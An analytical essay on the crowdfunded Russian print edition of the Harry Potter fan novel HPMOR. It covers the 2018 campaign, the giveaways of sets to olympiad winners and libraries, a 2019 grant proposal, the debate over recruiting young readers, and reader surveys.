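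A volunteer translated the Sequences into Slovak, and some people shared the translation on social networks. The handful of Slovaks who ever came to a LessWrong meetup had all found the community online, none of them through the translation. Slovak has far fewer speakers than Russian, so the result may not carry over, but it is what one would expect if the people most drawn to this material already read English.

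The funder Open Philanthropy was more optimistic. In *Update to Open Philanthropy's Translation Program*, a notice edited during 2023, it offered to pay for translations because having such material only in English "significantly limits how many people the content can reach". It described translation as a concrete task aimed at a serious bottleneck in community-building. By March 2023 it wanted people who could work at least 20 hours a week.

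Age probably matters more than nationality here. A Russian computer science student needs English for their course and could read LessWrong in the original. A fourteen-year-old who loves Harry Potter might be able to read the novel only in Russian, and would need several more years of English before starting the Sequences. A translated essay or a friendly group could introduce that reader to AI risk years earlier. Russian organisers also had trouble following up with school-age readers. According to the post *I'm confused about this discrepancy between LessWrong and EA Forum*, they had contact details for 1,500 current and former students who had received HPMOR as olympiad winners, but almost no time to write to them.

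Local groups' records can overstate or understate the book's influence. A regular at Kocherga who had read HPMOR may have first heard of it there, rather than coming because of it. The records also miss readers who went straight to English-language sites, such as a Chinese student who ran out of translated chapters, finished the novel on hpmor.com and joined LessWrong under an English pseudonym.

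## The crowdfunded Russian print edition

The sets that people collected from Kocherga came from a crowdfunding campaign on the Russian site Planeta.ru. Mikhail Samin launched it on 17 July 2018, with about 200 helpers, to print the Russian translation of HPMOR in three hardcover volumes. He planned to make 1,000 sets and asked for 1.086 million roubles, then about $17,000. The campaign reached that goal within 30 hours. When it closed on 30 September, it had raised 11.4 million roubles, about $175,000, from 7,278 people.

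Samin had already published a Russian edition of *The Gospel of the Flying Spaghetti Monster*, the mock scripture of the parody religion Pastafarianism, and had led the Russian Pastafarian Church for a year. In his LessWrong profile, he also describes years of political activism, including coordinating election observers in a Moscow district. He now runs two small AI safety nonprofits and has given more than $60,000 to MIRI. Most of the figures for the print run come from him, and he has an obvious reason to want the book to have mattered.

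Even the original goal was ambitious for Planeta.ru, which started in 2012 as a way for bands to take advance orders for albums. By February 2019 the site had funded more than 4,500 projects of all kinds for a total of about a billion roubles, an average of roughly 220,000 roubles each. Samin's goal was about five times that average, and the campaign raised about fifty times the average.

HPMOR was the biggest crowdfunding project in Russia for one day in the autumn of 2018, until a campaign for a Russian edition of the board game *Gloomhaven* on CrowdRepublic overtook it. In November, the news outlet The New Times appealed for help with a fine of 22 million roubles and raised the money in four days, as The Moscow Times (2018) reported. That appeal raised nearly twice as much as the novel, though a strict list might count it separately because The New Times was asking for donations, while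 most people who backed the novel or the game expected a product in return. Samin still describes his campaign as the most funded in Russian history.

### Why the edition had to be non-commercial

Eksmo, a commercial Russian publisher, had asked for permission to publish HPMOR, but Rowling and her agents refused. Yudkowsky's general permission to reuse his fan fiction covered only his own words.

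Yudkowsky had already ruled out the usual way around this problem, which is to remove the borrowed material, as E. L. James did when she turned her *Twilight* fan fiction into *Fifty Shades of Grey*. When David Whelan of Vice suggested this in 2015, Yudkowsky replied that HPMOR made sense only against the background of Rowling's novels, since many of its scenes depend on scenes in hers. The remaining option was to publish an edition without anyone making money from it.

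Backers paid for their books, but Samin committed to spending at least as much on books and shipping as the campaign raised, including the cost of sets for libraries and education. In *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, Samin (2025) reported that the crowdfunded money had run out. He and his colleagues had spent about 2.2 million roubles of their own on sending out more sets and buying other books to go with them.

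The organisers turned to the Anti-Corruption Foundation, opposition politician Alexei Navalny's organisation, to show that the campaign was keeping to these terms. The news site Meduza reported in a headline on 2 October 2018 that the foundation would oversee the printing. Samin later wrote that the foundation had helped to audit the campaign and make sure it was non-commercial.

The foundation was a sensible choice because it was known for tracing money, and hiding a profit from it would have embarrassed everyone involved. But it was not a complete outsider, since Samin had helped it in his years as an activist and, by his account, Navalny's brother had read HPMOR in prison. It is unclear which accounts the foundation checked or whether it ever published its findings.

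Even an audit showing that nobody profited would not have given the organisers the permission that Eksmo had failed to get. It is unclear whether Rowling's agents approved of the fan edition or simply left it alone. Years after the campaign, the organisers still had thousands of sets and had to give them away because, as Samin put it in *I'm confused about this discrepancy between LessWrong and EA Forum*, "we can't actually sell these books".

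In the same discussion, a commenter assumed that the books came from a $28,000 grant for giving HPMOR to olympiad winners. Samin answered that the grant had no connection with him or his books, and that no EA money had gone into the printing. The size of the edition therefore reflects demand from readers rather than a funder's hopes for the book. More than 7,000 people in Russia paid for it, although they could read the text free online.

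### The printed books and how many there are

Lin Lobaryov, a former lead editor of the Russian fantasy and science fiction magazine *Mir Fantastiki*, compiled the three volumes, which have about 630 pages each. Yudkowsky supported the project, though its popularity surprised him, and wrote an introduction for the Russian edition. It is unclear whether the introduction mentions LessWrong or AI risk.

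People who write about the edition use "copies" and "books" to mean either sets or single volumes, so the numbers are hard to compare. The 2026 stock figure comes from Samin (2026), *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*.

| Number | What it counts | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sets | The original plan | July 2018 |
| 7,278 people | Backers | 30 September 2018 |
| About 11,000 sets | Sent to backers | About the start of 2023 |
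| About 21,000 sets | The whole print run | February 2025 |
| 61,000 or 63,000 volumes | The same print run, volume by volume | February 2025 and 2026 |
| About 15,000 sets | Given out so far, to backers and others | February 2025 |
| 5,500 sets, or about 16,000 volumes | Still in stock | May 2026 |

Samin has given the total as both 61,000 and 63,000 volumes. The higher figure equals 21,000 three-volume sets and the lower about 20,300, so he probably rounded one of the figures. A commenter in the 2025 discussion came up with 68,000, which is too high by either total.

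The roughly 5,000 copies that 3,000 people received through Kocherga must be sets, because 5,000 volumes would make fewer than 1,700 sets, too few for 3,000 people. If so, about two-fifths of the backers collected their books in Moscow, although some of the 3,000 may have been picking up orders for friends. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant write-up gives a figure of more than 7,000 copies, which is close to the number of backers, so Habryka may have counted people instead of sets.

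Samin raised about ten and a half times his goal and printed 21 times as many sets as he had planned. The goal was equivalent to 1,086 roubles per planned set, while the final total was about 540 roubles, or a little over $8, per set printed. Larger print runs are cheaper per copy because editing, layout and press setup cost much the same for 1,000 copies as for 20,000. Printing itself probably cost less than 540 roubles per set, because the campaign's money also paid for shipping.

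Backers received 11,000 of the 21,000 sets printed. The other 10,000 were printed because Samin could not keep the surplus and had promised books to olympiad winners and libraries, who began to receive theirs in larger numbers from December 2022. The total print run therefore shows how many sets the money could buy. The 11,000 sets that went to backers and the 7,278 people who paid are better measures of demand.

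### What the backers were paying for

On average, each backer gave about 1,570 roubles, or around $24 at the time. Since the whole translation was free online, most of them presumably wanted a printed copy, either for themselves or as a present. Many had probably read the novel already, since people rarely pay months in advance for a 1,900-page book by an author they have never tried when they could sample it for free.

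If so, much of the edition went to people who already knew HPMOR. The best evidence that it also reached new readers is that backers received about one and a half sets each. If every backer kept one set, about 3,700 were left for friends, relatives and school libraries. This estimate is rough because a few backers may have given money without ordering a book, and some collectors may have wanted a spare. It also leaves out people who discovered HPMOR through the campaign and read it online.

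The pledges are still good evidence that HPMOR had a large and committed Russian readership by 2018. Few amateur translations could attract 7,000 people willing to pay for a text they already had. The campaign also attracted about 200 helpers, while hpmor.com credits only 24 people with the translation. Both numbers are encouraging for a community organiser looking for volunteers.

However, the 11.4 million roubles pledged don't measure interest in AI risk, because people could back the campaign simply to get a printed copy. The board game *Gloomhaven* raised even more from people who wanted the game. The designer of Kocherga's leaflet thought that most people who collected sets there knew little about LessWrong or EA. If so, liking HPMOR had not been enough to make most of them look into either.

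The campaign's figures would not show whether a few of its 7,278 backers later went to work in AI safety. If one in a thousand did, that would be seven people, a meaningful number for a small field but far too few to affect the total raised. Finding them would require following individual backers for years, and there is no public record of anyone doing so.

### How the press and science popularisers received it

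On 16 August 2018, about halfway through the campaign, the news agency REGNUM presented HPMOR as the tale of "the boy who lived" for adults. It compared the project with earlier printings of fan fiction, which had been small. After the campaign closed, Meduza and the magazine Sobaka.ru both led with the crowdfunding record. On 6 October, the independent newspaper Novaya Gazeta described the publication as the largest of its kind, under the headline "Sanity in Russia can lead to dissent".

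None of the four headlines mentions AI. A Russian who read only the headlines would have learned that a Harry Potter book for adults had broken a record, that Navalny's foundation was watching, and that thinking clearly might be politically risky. The last three articles came out after 30 September, too late to bring in pledges, but they could still have sent people to the free online text.

The political angle would have been familiar to Russian readers. Beliavskyi (2026), in *Book Review*, discusses *The Politics of Fantasy*, in which Eliot Borenstein argues that Harry Potter became a cultural battleground in Russia. The state and the Orthodox Church saw Western fantasy as a threat to traditional values, while others used Voldemort and his followers as metaphors in arguments about Navalny and, later, the war in Ukraine. A novel in which a boy questions every authority he meets, printed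 by an activist and audited by the opposition, was easy to read as part of that dispute. This may have been another motive unrelated to AI for some of the campaign's backers.

Beliavskyi studies Russian-language fan fiction and mentions HPMOR only as an example of a work that became popular in the West. One short review is weak evidence, but it suggests that a specialist could easily overlook the Russian edition, despite the talk of records and its enormous size by the standards of fan printing.

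The book won support from people scientifically minded Russians were likely to trust. *We give the book “Harry Potter and the Methods of Rational Thinking”*, an undated announcement by the organisers that prog.world republished in machine translation, lists four people who recommended it. Alexander Panchin is a science writer who sits on the Russian Academy of Sciences' commission against pseudoscience. Vladimir Bragin coaches Moscow's team for the national mathematics olympiad. Dmitry Vetrov, a professor at HSE, leads research there on deep learning and on Bayesian methods, which use probability to revise beliefs based on evidence. Galina Yuzefovich is a literary critic.

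The list shows that HPMOR had admirers well outside fan fiction, but not what Russian scientists or critics thought of it in general, because the organisers chose whom to quote. Yuzefovich's support is perhaps the most surprising, as critics seldom recommend amateur sequels and retellings. Bragin's support probably mattered more for reaching gifted schoolchildren, who would know him or know of him through competitions.

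Vetrov is the only one of the four whose field is AI, and recommending a novel does not mean he shares its author's view of AI's dangers. In the announcement, the organisers described HPMOR as a book that popularises critical thinking and EA. They hoped that talented people who read it would "bring more value to the world". They addressed AI risk through a second book, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which they offered to winners in mathematics and computer science.

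Publicity continued long after the campaign. Around the start of 2023, Samin wrote that people who had read HPMOR, or had heard good things about it, ran news and popular science outlets with millions of followers. The authorities had banned some of these outlets after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the outlets could still reach their followers on Telegram. According to *I'm confused about this discrepancy between LessWrong and EA Forum*, the largest Russian broker advertised HPMOR to celebrate the New Year and quoted Yudkowsky.

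### The claim of 250,000 readers

Samin has also said that he got 250,000 people to read HPMOR, but there is no published explanation of how he arrived at that number. The claim probably dates from 2024, before August, because he made it alongside a count of 1,300 sets sent to competition winners, and that count had reached 1,400 by August.

The printed sets can account for only a small part of the 250,000 readers. In August 2024 the organisers still had more than 7,000 of the 21,000 sets, so they had given out fewer than 14,000. Each of those would have needed about 18 readers to reach that total. Library copies might eventually have that many, but a set on a private shelf is more likely to have two or three, and its owner had often read the book before buying it. Even three new readers per set would total only about 42,000. The remaining 208,000 or so would have to be people who read the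 translation online because of the campaign or later publicity.

Samin's own expectations suggest that 208,000 online readers is a lot to attribute to publicity. Around the start of 2023, when he was planning to advertise the free sets, he estimated that media posts might lead up to 30,000 people to read HPMOR online if everything went well. He called the estimate uncertain and said he based it on previous experience. Reaching 208,000 readers would take about seven rounds of publicity as successful as he hoped that one would be. The 2018 campaign may have done far better than a typical round, because it lasted two and a half months and made national news, but there are no figures for how many people it led to the Russian text.

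The number also looks high compared with HPMOR's worldwide readership. Scott Alexander wrote in 2025 that hundreds of thousands of people had read it. If the total were 500,000, Samin would be responsible for half of those readers, in a single language. This doesn't refute the claim, because Alexander was giving a rough impression and the true total may be much larger. Russian readers may also be unusually numerous.

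The 250,000 may be visitors to a website. Site statistics usually count browsers or devices, so a person who starts a chapter on a phone and finishes it on a laptop can be counted twice. They also include everyone who opens the first page and leaves, and only a small fraction of visitors may finish a novel of 122 chapters. A count of visitors to the last chapter would be more informative, although it would miss people who downloaded the e-book.

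It is also unclear how many readers Samin "got", because some would have found the translation through friends or search engines anyway. It was already online and popular before July 2018, or the campaign could hardly have met its goal in 30 hours. One could estimate how many readers Samin added by comparing monthly new readers before and after the campaign and looking for jumps when a large outlet mentioned the book. The site's traffic records might make this possible, but there is no public analysis of them.

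## Giving the printed books to olympiad winners and libraries

In December 2022, Samin and his colleagues began sending olympiad winners free sets from the surplus of roughly 10,000, hoping some of the winners would go on to work on AI safety. Two years later, they had done almost nothing to follow up.

### Who could have a set

In an announcement that prog.world republished, the organisers invited anyone at school or university who met at least one of their conditions to apply through a short form, and directed everyone else to the free text online. Samin's descriptions mention winners of international and Russian olympiads in mathematics, computing, physics, chemistry, biology and economics. A courier delivered the books within a few days in Russia, while post to other countries took a few weeks.

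These students already had good prospects. Victoria Portnaya writes in *How Russia's educational 'Olympiads' end up spreading anti-regime attitudes* that success in an olympiad can get a student into university without the entrance exams, and that winners of the final stage in Moscow receive 500,000 roubles. She considers the brightest of them the people most likely to join Russia's elites. She also writes that shared preparation courses create groups with close social ties, which would help a book pass between students. Her analysis of exam questions covered only social studies, so her conclusion that olympiads spread liberal ideas may not apply to mathematicians.

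Winners in mathematics and computing could also ask for Russell's *Human Compatible*, which the announcement described as a book about the alignment problem, the subject of Yudkowsky's own research. A student who ordered both books could go from the novel to a serious argument about AI risk without finding LessWrong first. About 250 of the first 400 recipients asked for Russell's book, although requesting a free book takes little effort and doesn't mean the student read it. The organisers later added *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's future, and by August 2024 they had sent out hundreds of copies of the two.

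They had also planned to include a printed career guide from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do a lot of good. They translated the guide but published it only electronically.

The organisers later extended the offer beyond olympiad winners. Hundreds of sets went to students of computer science and machine learning. Samin hoped that the Yandex School of Data Analysis, a leading route into machine learning in Russia, would give sets to students who finished a course and shared their email addresses, but it is unclear whether the school agreed. A volunteer wrote a small hacking puzzle for finalists in the national cybersecurity olympiad who had not won, and sent books to those who solved it. Sets also went to participants in the summer conference of a mathematics tournament between cities. One commenter thought that tournament was a better way to find clever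 children from remote places, because reaching the national olympiad requires success at a regional one. The commenter's information was about 35 years old, and Samin believed that the national olympiad's organisers paid for winners of regional rounds to travel.

### Samin's reasoning and the law that hurried him

Around the start of 2023, Samin explained that he expected talented students to read HPMOR, share it with friends, and pick up some values close to those of EA. The organisers would then email them about 80,000 Hours, EA and specific causes. He expected some of them to join the EA community and get more involved in whichever cause interested them. AI alignment was the only cause for which he expected to have material in Russian.

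Samin's evidence was that most Russians in EA had arrived by reading HPMOR and then the Sequences, and that many of them now worked full-time for EA organisations or as independent researchers. In January 2025, he went further and wrote that approximately everyone of Russian origin in AI safety had got into it because of the book. He called this anecdotal. Even if he is right, we would also need to know how many Russian readers never entered the field. Most of the people he had in mind must have found the novel before the giveaway began, probably through friends or online, and a student who receives it as a prize may be less interested than they were.

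Samin thought the book worked mainly by getting readers to care about saving the world and then act on it. He thought scenes such as the one with the mirror also give some intuition about AI, but that this matters much less. He also saw a possible benefit that would not require anyone to change career, and so would not appear in a count of safety workers. If future Russian machine learning researchers knew the book, it might be easier to persuade them not to build something dangerous or provoke other countries into doing so. One reason he gave for approaching the Yandex school was to prevent Russia from starting an AI arms race.

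The organisers had planned to print the career guide first and send it with HPMOR, but changed the order because of a new law. In December 2022, the month the giveaway began, Vladimir Putin signed a law against spreading "LGBT propaganda", Novaya Gazeta Europe reported. Samin understood it to forbid all sorts of mentions of LGBT people in books. He could not tell whether HPMOR was at risk, so he thought it better to give away many sets quickly.

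His worry was reasonable, because the authorities later acted against fan fiction. In July 2024 the media regulator, Roskomnadzor, blocked Ficbook, the largest Russian-language fan fiction archive, three days after warning its owners about same-sex stories. The site normally had more than 100 million views a month. Its owners agreed to restrict those stories in Russia. A blogger told Novaya Gazeta Europe that nobody really understood what counted as propaganda. There is no public record of the authorities acting against HPMOR, which is very different from the romances that got Ficbook into trouble.

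The law also affected which students Samin was willing to approach. When a commenter suggested looking beyond mathematics and computing, he rejected students of policy and foreign policy as too risky, noting that Russia treats an "international LGBT movement" as an extremist organisation. He also doubted that people who chose those careers in Russia would share his values. Another commenter proposed working through existing Russian institutions for gifted children, since students might be more open to a book from somebody they trusted. Samin replied that the institutions' government-appointed heads might object to the book if they read it. Giving the books directly to students also gave him their contact details.

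Students received the novel early, before there was a printed career guide or a working system of follow-up emails. Despite this hurry, more than half of the 10,000 surplus sets remained in May 2026.

### Where the sets went

The table follows the sets by date. All the figures come from the organisers.

| Date | Sent to olympiad winners | Sent to libraries | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the start of 2023 | 400 | No figure | 8,000–9,000 without a planned use |
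| Undated, probably early 2023 | 550, and about 100 on the way | No figure | No figure |
| August 2024 | 1,400 | More than 1,000 | More than 7,000 |
| January 2025 | About 1,500 | 2,126 | About 6,000 |

In January 2025, the 11,000 sets for backers, 1,500 for winners, 2,126 for libraries and several hundred for other students came to about 15,000, which matches the total Samin gave. Adding the 6,000 in stock gives the full print run of 21,000.

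The organisers sent winners 400 sets in the first few weeks but only about 100 in the five months after August 2024. By then, most of the winners who wanted the book had probably received it, and each year's olympiads produce a limited number of new winners. Libraries took about 1,100 sets over the same five months.

Samin sent books only to libraries that filled in a form, because he doubted that many people would borrow a set unless a librarian recommended it. He called sending sets to random libraries "cool" but hoped somebody would think of something better. The organisers cannot contact people who borrow a library copy, so the giveaway increasingly reached readers whom nobody could follow up with.

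The giveaway also slowed, with the stock falling only from about 6,000 sets to 5,500 between January 2025 and May 2026, or roughly 30 a month. At that rate it would last until around 2041, although both stock figures are rounded and a large order could use it up sooner. Sending sets to Russian speakers abroad would be expensive, since Samin put postage outside Russia at $40 to $100 a set. He knew of no EA groups at Russian universities that could hand them out, and most organisers of the city groups had left the country.

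### What it cost and what came of it

Delivering a set to someone's door cost around $5 on average, according to Samin, so delivery cost about $7,500 for the 1,500 winners and about $10,600 for libraries. Printing added at most about $8 a set. The olympiad giveaway therefore cost under $20,000, not counting the extra books by Russell and Ord or the organisers' time.

The giveaway was cheap by the standards of AI safety funding. In its April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $30,000 each to several people for independent research. Most funders would probably consider the giveaway good value if even one person chose a career in AI safety because of it, but its low cost would do little to justify it if nobody did.

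The organisers emailed some school students who had received the books about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, and "a couple of them became fellows". This is the only documented result. Fellows do not necessarily go on to work on AI safety, and strong students might have heard of the programme anyway. It is also unclear how many people received the email, and therefore what share of them became fellows.

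Nobody can calculate the rate at which recipients entered AI safety work, because there is no count of those who did. The number of new readers is also unknown, since some of the 1,500 recipients had read HPMOR before they asked for it and others may never have read their copy. Many recipients were also too young to have careers. A student who was sixteen in December 2022 would have been nineteen or twenty in late 2026, and probably still at university.

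Even a full count of recipients working in AI safety would not show what they would have done without the book. Everyone who got a set had asked for one, often after seeing recommendations from scientists and critics. Winners who ignored the offer would make a poor comparison group because they were probably already less interested in these ideas. As a better test, the organisers could email a randomly chosen half of the recipients first, then compare the two halves a year or two later. This would measure the effect of the emails rather than the novel, but the emails were an essential part of the plan, and the organisers already have the addresses.

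### Why nobody wrote to the winners

In January 2025, Samin publicly asked for someone to take over the list of 1,500 students and former students, which included more than 60 IMO and IOI medallists. He had no time to use it, and others in the Russian-speaking EA community were busy too. The job was also hard to fill because he wanted somebody who spoke Russian, understood the case for AI risk and had good judgement.

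He suggested starting with the medallists. The volunteer would look through the list, send the most promising people a short summary of the danger from AI, and offer them a call. Samin argued that, for most researchers who could do this, it would be more valuable than their technical research, because it might bring in highly capable new researchers. Even spending an hour on each of 60 medallists would take less than two working weeks. Samin had not done this himself, either because his schedule was very full or because he thought his own projects were worth more.

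The lack of follow-up is a serious weakness in the programme, because its original rationale relied on emails to lead students from the novel to a community and a cause. Without the emails, recipients had to find these on their own. *Human Compatible* gave some a start, and others may have looked up Yudkowsky, but a student who simply enjoyed the story had no particular reason to read that book or look him up.

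Samin has since published some recipients' opinions of HPMOR. There is no public record of anyone taking over the list or offering calls to the medallists, or of any result beyond the Atlas fellows.

### The separate grant of 2019

In 2019 Mikhail Yagudin asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $28,000 to give copies of HPMOR to olympiad contestants, a separate plan that is easy to confuse with Samin's. The copies were for the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) in Kyiv that year and the 2020 IMO, planned for Saint Petersburg. He expected about 200 recipients at the first and 450 at the second. The grant description mentions winners, but the Fund later clarified that everyone who qualified to compete would receive a set.

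Yagudin based the request on a maximum price of $43 a set, or just under $28,000 for 650 sets. Each set had four hardcover volumes, printed on demand. The copies were almost certainly in English, since the Russian edition has three volumes, the contestants came from many countries, and Yagudin planned to add a leaflet by CFAR.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers recommended the grant, but the Fund never paid it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the Fund's payments, was still deciding when a private donor stepped in, according to the Fund. The $28,000 is therefore not part of the total the Fund paid out in that round.

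In arguing for the grant, Oliver Habryka wrote that a substantial number of the leading people in his community had joined because of HPMOR and credited it with much of their approach to the long-term future. These people included some of that round's grantees and some of those who chose them. This testimony is informed, but people who joined because of a book may overestimate its effect on others.

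Habryka also argued that the book shows readers from the inside how someone forms a hypothesis, tests it and throws it out when the prediction fails. The story's world obeys the scientific ideas it teaches, and an attentive reader can use them to work out the ending. Habryka considered this good practice for solving real problems, since it trains people to treat the world as something they can understand. But many readers didn't work out who Quirrell was, so the training may have worked less well than he hoped.

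Habryka thought olympiads selected strongly for intelligence and, to a lesser degree, for conscientiousness and creativity. Contestants were also young enough to change direction, as many had not yet chosen a university. He had visited SPARC, a summer programme on reasoning for gifted students, and found the participants altruistic and ambitious. The leaflet would tell contestants about SPARC and its European counterpart, ESPR, which could take in those who wanted more after reading the book.

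Habryka said the team was the weakest part of the case for the grant. He did not know Yagudin, and nobody had strongly endorsed Yagudin to him. It reassured him that Yagudin was coordinating with SPARC and with the people behind the Russian printing. Samin later denied any such coordination and said he had been surprised to learn of the grant in 2019. If Samin is right, one of Habryka's two reasons for trusting the team was mistaken. It is unclear how the misunderstanding arose.

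More than two-thirds of the money was for the IMO, which the organisers moved online because of the pandemic. Samin, who described the contest as cancelled, thought the team should have returned most of the grant. It is unclear how many contestants at either competition received the book, or what happened to any leftover money. Samin also doubted that Yagudin's team could contact the recipients. The 2019 grant is therefore even weaker evidence about later careers than the Russian giveaway.

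### Was it worth the money?

A critic, Morgan, argued in 2019 that the Fund had no evidence that buying HPMOR was among the best uses of $28,000. Morgan said that if the aim was to interest contestants in EA, Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save* was cheaper and about the subject, and a link to Singer's talk would be free. Yagudin replied that the contests would probably not have accepted such books as prizes, and that it had helped that the organisers he approached had read HPMOR. Habryka defended the grant by arguing that grantmakers should back whatever they think will work best, even if they cannot easily show their evidence to others.

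Morgan was right that nobody had compared the options. A small trial could have done so by giving Singer's book to some contestants and HPMOR to others, then surveying them a year later about what they had read and done. But Yagudin's reply also matters, because a more relevant book can't help if the contest refuses to hand it out.

The objection is weaker against Samin's giveaway because the books were surplus and he could not legally sell them. He also could not offer them in return for donations to foreign EA charities, because people living in Russia could not transfer money abroad. Without the giveaway, most of the sets would probably have stayed in storage.

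Critics also doubted that people would read the books. In 2025 one assumed that the vast majority of recipients had either left HPMOR unread or enjoyed it without caring about its message. People discussing the 2019 grant had also worried that four heavy volumes might put readers off. One suggested giving out only the first part of the book and inviting contestants to write in for the rest. Habryka preferred full sets. He had lent parts of his own printed copy to at least five people, and thought perhaps one of them would have read the book if given only a link or a short sample.

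Samin's request form solved much of this problem, since a student who has asked for a 1,900-page novel is more likely to read it than one who receives it at a prize-giving. But it also made the recipients more self-selected, which made it harder to tell how the book affected them.

### Were olympiad winners the right audience?

Two IMO medallists disagreed about the plan under Samin's post. One thought medallists were not an especially useful audience and saw no value in giving the novel to potential alignment researchers. The other, who had come to AI safety partly through HPMOR, called the plan extremely reasonable.

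There is good evidence that success in olympiads predicts success in mathematics. In the 2019 discussion, a commenter cited research by Agarwal and Gaule, who found that IMO gold medallists were 50 times more likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, than people with doctorates from the top ten American mathematics departments. This supports Habryka's view that the contests find exceptional talent, but it doesn't show whether the medallists would want to work on AI safety or be good at choosing which problems to study.

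Morgan also questioned teaching reasoning to contestants who must already be better at it than almost anyone. A defender of the grant replied that thinking clearly about large, vague questions is a rarer skill than solving hard exercises, and that even very bright students seldom learn it. The defender was probably right that the skills differ, because an olympiad problem has a definite answer that somebody has already found, but it is much less certain that a novel can teach the rarer skill.

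### Recruiting the young

The harshest comment on Samin's post was that it "screams 'cult tactic'". The commenter asked whether EA was supposed to find high-value people who would help EA, or high-value projects that would help everyone else. Samin answered that AI was probably the most important problem humanity had ever faced. He wanted capable people to learn about it and to have the chance to work on it if they decided they wanted to.

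Some features of the giveaway support him. Students had to ask for the books, and the announcement was open about their links to EA and AI alignment. Recipients didn't have to attend or pay for anything, and they could throw the books away. Samin also disliked the idea of leaving copies in hotels and restaurants, which he thought came close to spamming people. Another commenter said it was too much like the Mormon books in Marriott hotels.

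Other features are more troubling. Many recipients were still at school, and the organisers valued direct delivery partly because it gave them the students' contact details. Samin wrote that he wanted to "alignment-pill" the recipients, internet slang for converting someone to a point of view, which is hard to reconcile with his promise to let them judge for themselves. It is unclear whether the organisers told students on the request form to expect emails about EA and AI. Asking for separate permission on the form, and also asking the parents of minors, would address much of the criticism with almost no extra work.

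The 2019 plan had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Habryka wrote that attempts to change the lives of minors should respect their autonomy and avoid social pressure. He relied on the two olympiads, which had experience in protecting children, to hand out the books. But Yagudin, worried about EA's reputation, had not approached the organisers as a representative of EA, and Habryka expected the books to have no significant link to it. This protected EA from embarrassment if contestants disliked the novel, but made it harder for contestants and organisers to see why someone was offering it.

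Some supporters of the 2019 grant did not want to recruit anyone. One wrote that contestants should learn to think better, independently and with the long term in mind, and that it would be fine if some then found major flaws in EA. Habryka largely agreed, though he also saw value in showing contestants that a community concerned with the long-term future existed. Teaching contestants to think better is a more defensible aim than recruiting them. The organisers would also have to count a thoughtful critic of EA as a success, whereas a tally of new safety researchers would leave that person out.

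Outsiders still see the book mainly as a recruiting tool. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) lists "a Harry Potter fanfic used as a recruiting pipeline" among the strange things he finds around the rationalist community, along with workshops that former participants called coercive. He reasonably argues that the public should scrutinize the community because its members work at AI laboratories, safety institutes and the charities that fund them.

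Samin's plan can fairly be called a "recruiting pipeline", since it was meant to take students from a book, through emails, to a research career. The term poorly describes what the organisers did, because they sent 1,500 students a novel and then, apart from the message about Atlas, made almost no effort to recruit them.

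## What surveys of readers show

The organisers of the Russian giveaway asked recipients what they thought of the novel. Samin reported in *What do Russian olympiad winners think of HPMOR*, posted on LessWrong on 1 May 2026, that over half of the people had rated the books 10 out of 10. This is the closest any survey has come to studying readers of a translation, and it measures only how much they liked the novel.

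Surveys of LessWrong users and effective altruists are more relevant to careers. But they were in English, and no published survey breaks down answers about HPMOR by country or by the language people read it in. Nobody has therefore measured how many readers of the translations went on to work on AI safety.

### Ten out of ten

Samin had given Claude, Anthropic's AI model, access to the organisers' statistics and asked it to make a web page presenting them. He warned that some details on the page, other than the data, might be wrong. His post does not give the number or share of recipients who answered, and it mentions no question about AI.

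The ratings probably come from a feedback form that the organisers ask people to complete some time after the books arrive. Samin has said that the form isn't very central to the project and that the long-term impact is tricky to measure.

The result is hard to interpret without the sample size. About 1,700 olympiad winners have received HPMOR from the organisers. If 1,200 of them returned the form, more than 600 gave the books top marks, which would be impressive for a 1,900-page novel. If only 100 returned it, the number could be as low as 51, and many of the other 1,600 might have stopped reading in the first volume.

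People who enjoyed the novel are also more likely to return a form about it than people who stopped after three chapters. Some had read the text online before asking for a set, so they already knew they liked it. "The books" may refer to more than the three volumes of HPMOR, since many winners also received Russell's *Human Compatible* or Ord's *The Precipice*.

The ratings show that some of the winners read the novel and loved it. This is a partial answer to the critic who assumed that most copies went unread or only amused their owners. But a student could give HPMOR full marks for its jokes and plot without ever thinking about AI.

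### Who wanted a book about AI

The winners' response to a later offer is more informative. The organisers bought 1,500 copies of the Russian edition of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book about the danger of superhuman AI, and emailed 1,700 winners who had already received HPMOR. Samin says they shipped 173 printed copies and sent 43 e-books within a few days. The message is undated, but the book first came out in 2025, so the organisers must have emailed the winners after Samin's public appeal that January for someone to take over the list.

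At most 216 people, or about one in eight, had taken up the offer by then, though the final number may be higher. This is better evidence than the ratings because we know how many people received the email, and anyone who ordered the book must have been at least curious about its subject. These students had met AI risk ideas, which is the third of the five steps from reader to AI safety worker.

HPMOR's contribution is harder to judge. Some of the 216 were presumably fans who would have ordered any book by Yudkowsky. Others may have wanted the book because AI was in the news. If the organisers had made the same offer to winners who had never received the novel, they could have compared the two response rates. A much higher share of the early recipients had asked for *Human Compatible*, but they were already filling in a request form and only had to add a second book.

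### LessWrong users who came through the novel

The strongest survey evidence that HPMOR led readers to AI risk ideas is now thirteen years old. In the 2013 LessWrong survey, a quarter of the 1,636 respondents (about 410 people) had found the site through the novel, which was still unfinished.

The result counts the LessWrong users who had come through HPMOR, but it doesn't show how many of the novel's readers became LessWrong users. If 50,000 people had read the novel by then, to take an invented number, 410 would be less than 1% of them. The true number of converts was certainly higher than 410, because many users never took the survey, but nobody knows by how much. *2012 Survey Results* (2012), the write-up of the previous year's survey, describes the size of the community as unknown. That survey collected 1,195 responses in 23 days, but only about five a day were arriving in the last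 week, so keeping it open longer would have added few more.

Almost half the respondents to one LessWrong survey had come from either HPMOR or Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky's earlier blog. An early reader of the surveys also asked how those respondents had found the novel or the blog. If a friend who already used LessWrong recommended the novel, that friend might otherwise have recommended the site itself a month later. The respondent could then truthfully answer "through HPMOR" even though the novel had made little difference.

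The 2013 figure is not a reliable guide to today's LessWrong. Readers then were waiting for new chapters, discussing their theories and following the author's notes, while someone who reads the finished book now has less reason to visit the site. Later surveys also drew fewer people. In *2022 Survey Results*, 185 people gave their age, and 552 did in the 2023 survey.

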